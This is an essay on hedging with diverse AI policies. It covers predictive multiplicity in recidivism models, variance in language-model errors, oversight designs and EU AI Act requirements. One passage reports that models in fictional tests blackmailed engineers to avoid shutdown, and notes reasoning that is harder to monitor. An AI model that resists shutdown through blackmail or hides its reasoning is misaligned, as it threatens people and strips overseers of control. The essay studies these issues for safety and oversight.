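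A system's average failure rate in testing is a poor guide when new conditions change how often it uses each policy. Suppose it uses one policy in 1 of every 10,000 cases. In 10,000 random tests, there is a 37% chance that this policy never runs. Even if the policy fails half the time, the system has a 61% chance of passing every test. The testers would then correctly conclude that the system fails in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 cases. If conditions changed so that the system used that policy in half of its cases, it would fail in a quarter of all cases.

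Random testing would take about 30 million cases to produce 3,000 uses of that mode. Testers can switch the mode on by hand instead, but they still need inputs like those it would handle in real use. These are scarce or missing because a hedge is meant for conditions that are rare or that nobody foresaw. Running an emergency policy on ordinary inputs mostly measures how it performs where the system would never use it. The researchers who damaged the six-legged robot could test its stored gaits properly because they had thought of those kinds of damage beforehand.

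Even a system with a single policy receives inputs that its tests did not include. Extra policies make this problem worse because they add behaviour that ordinary use almost never reveals.

### Equally accurate models that decide differently

Average test results don't show what a model would do in a particular case. Models with nearly the same accuracy can give the same person different predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two ways to measure it. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model that is nearly as accurate as the chosen one. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to one of those models.

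In their simplest example, four models classify 100 cases and each gets a different quarter of them wrong, so all four are 75% accurate. Switching from one model to any other changes 50 predictions, so discrepancy is 50%. On every case, one model disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

When there are only two possible answers, two models can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy, the share of cases on which they disagree, therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the chosen model has error rate R and developers accept alternatives with error rates up to ε higher, the limit is 2R + ε. Very accurate models can disagree on only a few cases, while models that predict crime can disagree on many because they make more errors.

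Marx and colleagues measured this on eight American datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, where the best simple models were wrong about a third of the time. The table lists their results alongside those of a more recent study of prisons in Catalonia, Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026).

| Data | Models compared | People with conflicting predictions |
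|---|---|---|
| Eight American datasets | All linear models within 1 point of the best | 4% to 53% |
| COMPAS, rearrest for any crime | All linear models within 1 point of the best | 44% |
| COMPAS, rearrest for any crime | Those found by ordinary training with varied settings | 10% |
| Prisons in Catalonia | 78 similarly accurate scoring models | About 30% |

The two rows for COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that American courts have used, show that ordinary retraining can miss most of the conflicting predictions. On the same data, a single rival model would have changed 17% of predictions. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, 72.9% of African Americans had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people.

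Singh and Castillo consider their result fairly reassuring. Two of their 78 models, picked at random, agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019, even though the models gave very different weights to the same facts. Nearly 70% of people received the same prediction from every model, but for the rest, two random models would conflict about 30% of the time. A wider search might also have found more conflicts, as it did with COMPAS.

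The models agreed so often because they made many of the same mistakes. Two models that were each right 65% of the time and erred independently would agree on only about 55% of people. Shared mistakes weaken an ensemble, but they also make individual decisions less arbitrary. Training models to disagree therefore increases the conflict that Singh and Castillo were glad to find limited.

### Explanations, appeals and responsibility

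With a single model, the developer makes this arbitrary choice once, and the people affected never learn that another choice would have changed their result. But a fixed model treats identical applicants alike, while a system that draws a model at random for each applicant may treat them differently. It may also give the same applicant a different answer on a second try, so applicants can improve their odds by reapplying. If a borderline applicant has a 30% chance of approval each time, the chance of being approved at least once in three attempts is 66%.

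Explanations also become less informative. A lender may truthfully tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against them, even though an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Marx and colleagues point out that an ambiguity of 44% means someone could produce conflicting explanations for 44% of predictions. Even models that agree on a decision can reach it in different ways. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "decision-basis multiplicity" and looks for it by comparing which features appear to have influenced each model. Such comparisons can suggest but do not prove that the models work differently inside.

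Marx and colleagues argue that people whose result depends on the choice of model should be able to contest that result and have a say in the choice. In practice, these people rarely know enough to object. Singh and Castillo propose a "built-in appeal" that gives each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. A prisoner is then rated likely to reoffend only if all the models agree, much as a system with advisers acts only if none of them objects.

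| Method | Accuracy | Wrongly rated likely to reoffend | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool now in use | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| One new model, on average | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The second column covers people who did not reoffend and the third covers people who did. Compared with a single new model, the rule spares many people a wrongly high rating but misses almost twice as many reoffenders. It does well on overall accuracy partly because most people do not reoffend. The researchers' training data also contained too many reoffenders, which pushed the individual models towards high scores. Choosing between the two kinds of error is a value judgement that the models cannot settle, and it would favour the single model where a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

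Averaging the models or picking one at random would also settle the conflicts. Singh and Castillo reject averaging because it makes a score harder to interpret, and random choice because the people concerned tend to dislike it. Under their rule, different people get their scores from different models, but each score comes from one readable formula that a lawyer can examine. Responsibility is also clearer, because a prison service can defend a published rule for resolving conflicts but couldn't justify the result of a random draw in a particular case.

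A system could also abstain whenever its models disagree. Its abstention rate would then equal its ambiguity, according to *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022). Based on the figures above, people would have to decide roughly 30% of the Catalan cases and 44% of the COMPAS cases.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Language models already behave inconsistently, without anyone designing them to. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of this inconsistency accounts for their mistakes. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

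error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of a model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

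They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain some of this, but the pattern also held across attempts at the same task. Attempts longer than the median were much less consistent than shorter ones, but similarly accurate.

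Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, variance tended to make up a growing share of their errors, though that trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors overall, so a larger share does not imply more random errors in total. The models date from 2025, and the main measurements cover tasks with a known right answer, so these results are weak evidence of how newer models behave when people disagree about the goal.

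Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That has some benefit for overseers, but it also makes failures harder to find and reproduce. A single test exposes a mistake that a model always makes on a given input, but if the model makes it only once in 50 attempts, ten attempts will miss it 82% of the time. An investigator who reruns the case after a failure will probably see the model get it right.

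As with the Fermi estimates, averaging reduced only the random part of the error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to 1/E. They note that averaging rarely works for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent usually can't undo its first attempt and try again.

### Behaviour that depends on context

A model can also behave consistently within each kind of situation but differently from one kind to another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found this in its own training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and conduct, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

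In earlier tests using fictional scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that training a model on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. The test became less informative because a good score was now mainly evidence that the model had learned to handle that kind of scenario. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour generalised better.

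A model that is inconsistent by accident has, in effect, several policies, but they are not a hedge because nobody chose them to fail in different conditions. Nobody has a list of them or knows what triggers each one, whereas developers who build diversity on purpose can count the alternatives, run each one separately and record which one acted. Unplanned inconsistency makes oversight harder, as deliberate diversity does, but doesn't reliably make the model more robust.

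Context-dependent behaviour also complicates any planned set of policies. If five policies are all language models that behave this way, testing each one in familiar contexts still misses behaviour that a distribution shift might cause.

### What uniformity hides

With a single fixed policy, a developer can investigate one failure and correct every copy, and users learn what to expect. But all the copies share the policy's undiscovered faults, so it may be predictable for years and then fail everywhere at once. As the earlier calculation with 20 policies showed, diversity makes this kind of failure less likely but makes at least one failure more likely. An overseer who can contain a single failure may reasonably prefer seeing small failures early to risking a failure of every copy.

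Disagreement can also tell an overseer something that a single model conceals. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose giving the people who use a system a "conflict ratio" for each person it assesses. If n₁ models predict one outcome and n₀ predict the other, the ratio is

min(n₁, n₀)/(n₁ + n₀)

The ratio is the share of models that disagree with the majority, so it is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If 26 of 78 models predict that someone will reoffend, the ratio is 0.33, and an official has good reason to look at the case more closely. A developer could release one model and use the others only to calculate the ratio.

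The warning works only if the models differ enough. In a test on artificial data, half of the cases were impossible to predict, so their true conflict ratio was 0.5. When Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 examples, the models behaved alike even on those cases, and the estimated ratio was far too low. A set of just 200 models, each trained on 800 examples drawn at random from the same data, gave a much more accurate estimate. A low ratio can therefore mean either that a case is clear or that the models are too similar.

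Showing the ratio might also counter automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Unlike a single confident score, a visible split gives a busy official a reason to hesitate. However, an official who sees a warning on 30% of cases may learn to ignore it.

### What an overseer sees in each design

The cost of diversity depends heavily on how the alternatives reach the outside world.

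| Design | What the overseer sees | Investigating a failure | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a policy at random and keeps no record | Different actions in the same situation | May be impossible to reproduce | Every policy |
| Selects a policy by a rule and logs the choice | Which policy acted, and when it changed | Run the logged policy on the same input | Every policy and the selection rule |
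| Uses one fixed policy, with advisers that can only stop it | One familiar policy, plus any objections | Run the fixed policy and the advisers again | The fixed policy, the stopping rule and the fallback |

In the first design, random choice harms oversight mainly when it leaves no record and any policy can act alone. If the system saves the random number behind each draw, an investigator can reproduce the decision exactly. Consensus sampling also draws at random, but it limits the risk from any one unsafe model.

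How often the system can switch policies also matters. With five policies and one choice per task, there are five ways to carry out a task. If the system can choose again at each of ten steps, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. A policy that takes over partway through a task may also start from a state it would never have reached on its own, and that tests of that policy alone therefore did not cover.

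A system that logs each switch between policies keeps most of the benefit of having several. The weak point is the selection rule, which can fail under distribution shift just as a policy can. Developers can limit the damage by allowing only a few policies and notifying the overseer of each switch. The log should come from the software that makes the switch, not from the model's own account of its reasons. Lindsey reports that one recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

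A fixed policy with advisers is the easiest design to oversee, because the advisers can't act on their own. Testers can concentrate on the fixed policy and on what happens when the system stops. However, this design gives up much of the hedge. If the fixed policy no longer works after a shift, the advisers can prevent harm but can't do the job in its place.

### The price in computing

Selecting a single policy for each case avoids most of the extra computation that an ensemble needs, although the system must still store every policy and perhaps run a selector. Using advisers for only some actions also saves computation. If four advisers, each as large as the main model, check only the riskiest 5% of actions, total computation rises by 20%, compared with 400% if they check every action. This saving depends on knowing which actions are risky, which is harder under unfamiliar conditions.

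Each extra answer reduces variance by less than the one before. By the 1/E rule, averaging two answers removes half of the variance, but going from 16 answers to 32 doubles the computation and removes only a further 3% of the original variance. Since averaging does not reduce bias, a developer might do better to spend the money on labelled examples from new conditions or on testing.

Delay can matter more than expense. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, treats response time as part of robustness in its guide for developers and advises them to test on hardware identical to the final system's. A group of models that passes its tests in a data centre may be too slow or too large for a car or a phone.

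### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses these questions most directly for uses it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing credit and controlling safety in transport.

The EU AI Act's rules on robustness allow diverse policies but do not require them. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers can achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions", such as backups or fail-safe plans. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it detects an anomaly or leaves its predetermined boundaries. This is closer to a fixed policy with a stopping rule than to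 a set of diverse policies.

AESIA's guide names ensembles as one way to make models more robust, but its advice on redundancy is mostly about backups, data centres in several places and safe failure. In one example, software that detects false crime reports runs at several sites so that a breakdown at one does not stop the service. Identical copies protect against a power cut, but they would all misclassify an unfamiliar kind of report in the same way.

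Article 15 also requires systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime. This appears to concern the level of performance, so a system that sometimes gave the same person different answers might comply if its accuracy stayed steady. Frohnapfel and colleagues read the Act more strictly and argue that arbitrary individual decisions conflict with it. They point to provisions that require developers to report accuracy for "specific persons". They present conflict ratios as one possible way to comply, but accept that supplying them for everyone a system assesses would go beyond what the Act now requires of the organisations that use the system.

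Human oversight sets a firmer limit on design. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system in a safe state. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility for preventing that bias between developers and users as asymmetric. Unlogged random switching between policies would make most of the overseers' tasks harder. Logged selection and advisers fit those tasks much better, if the overseers can understand the log and the advisers' objections.

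According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time.

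Even when the rules apply, they may do little to encourage developers to hedge against unforeseen conditions. Frohnapfel and colleagues read the Act as making developers responsible for uses they can reasonably foresee, but not for every out-of-distribution use a customer might make of a system. The law therefore gives developers the least reason to build a hedge for the conditions in which it would be most valuable.
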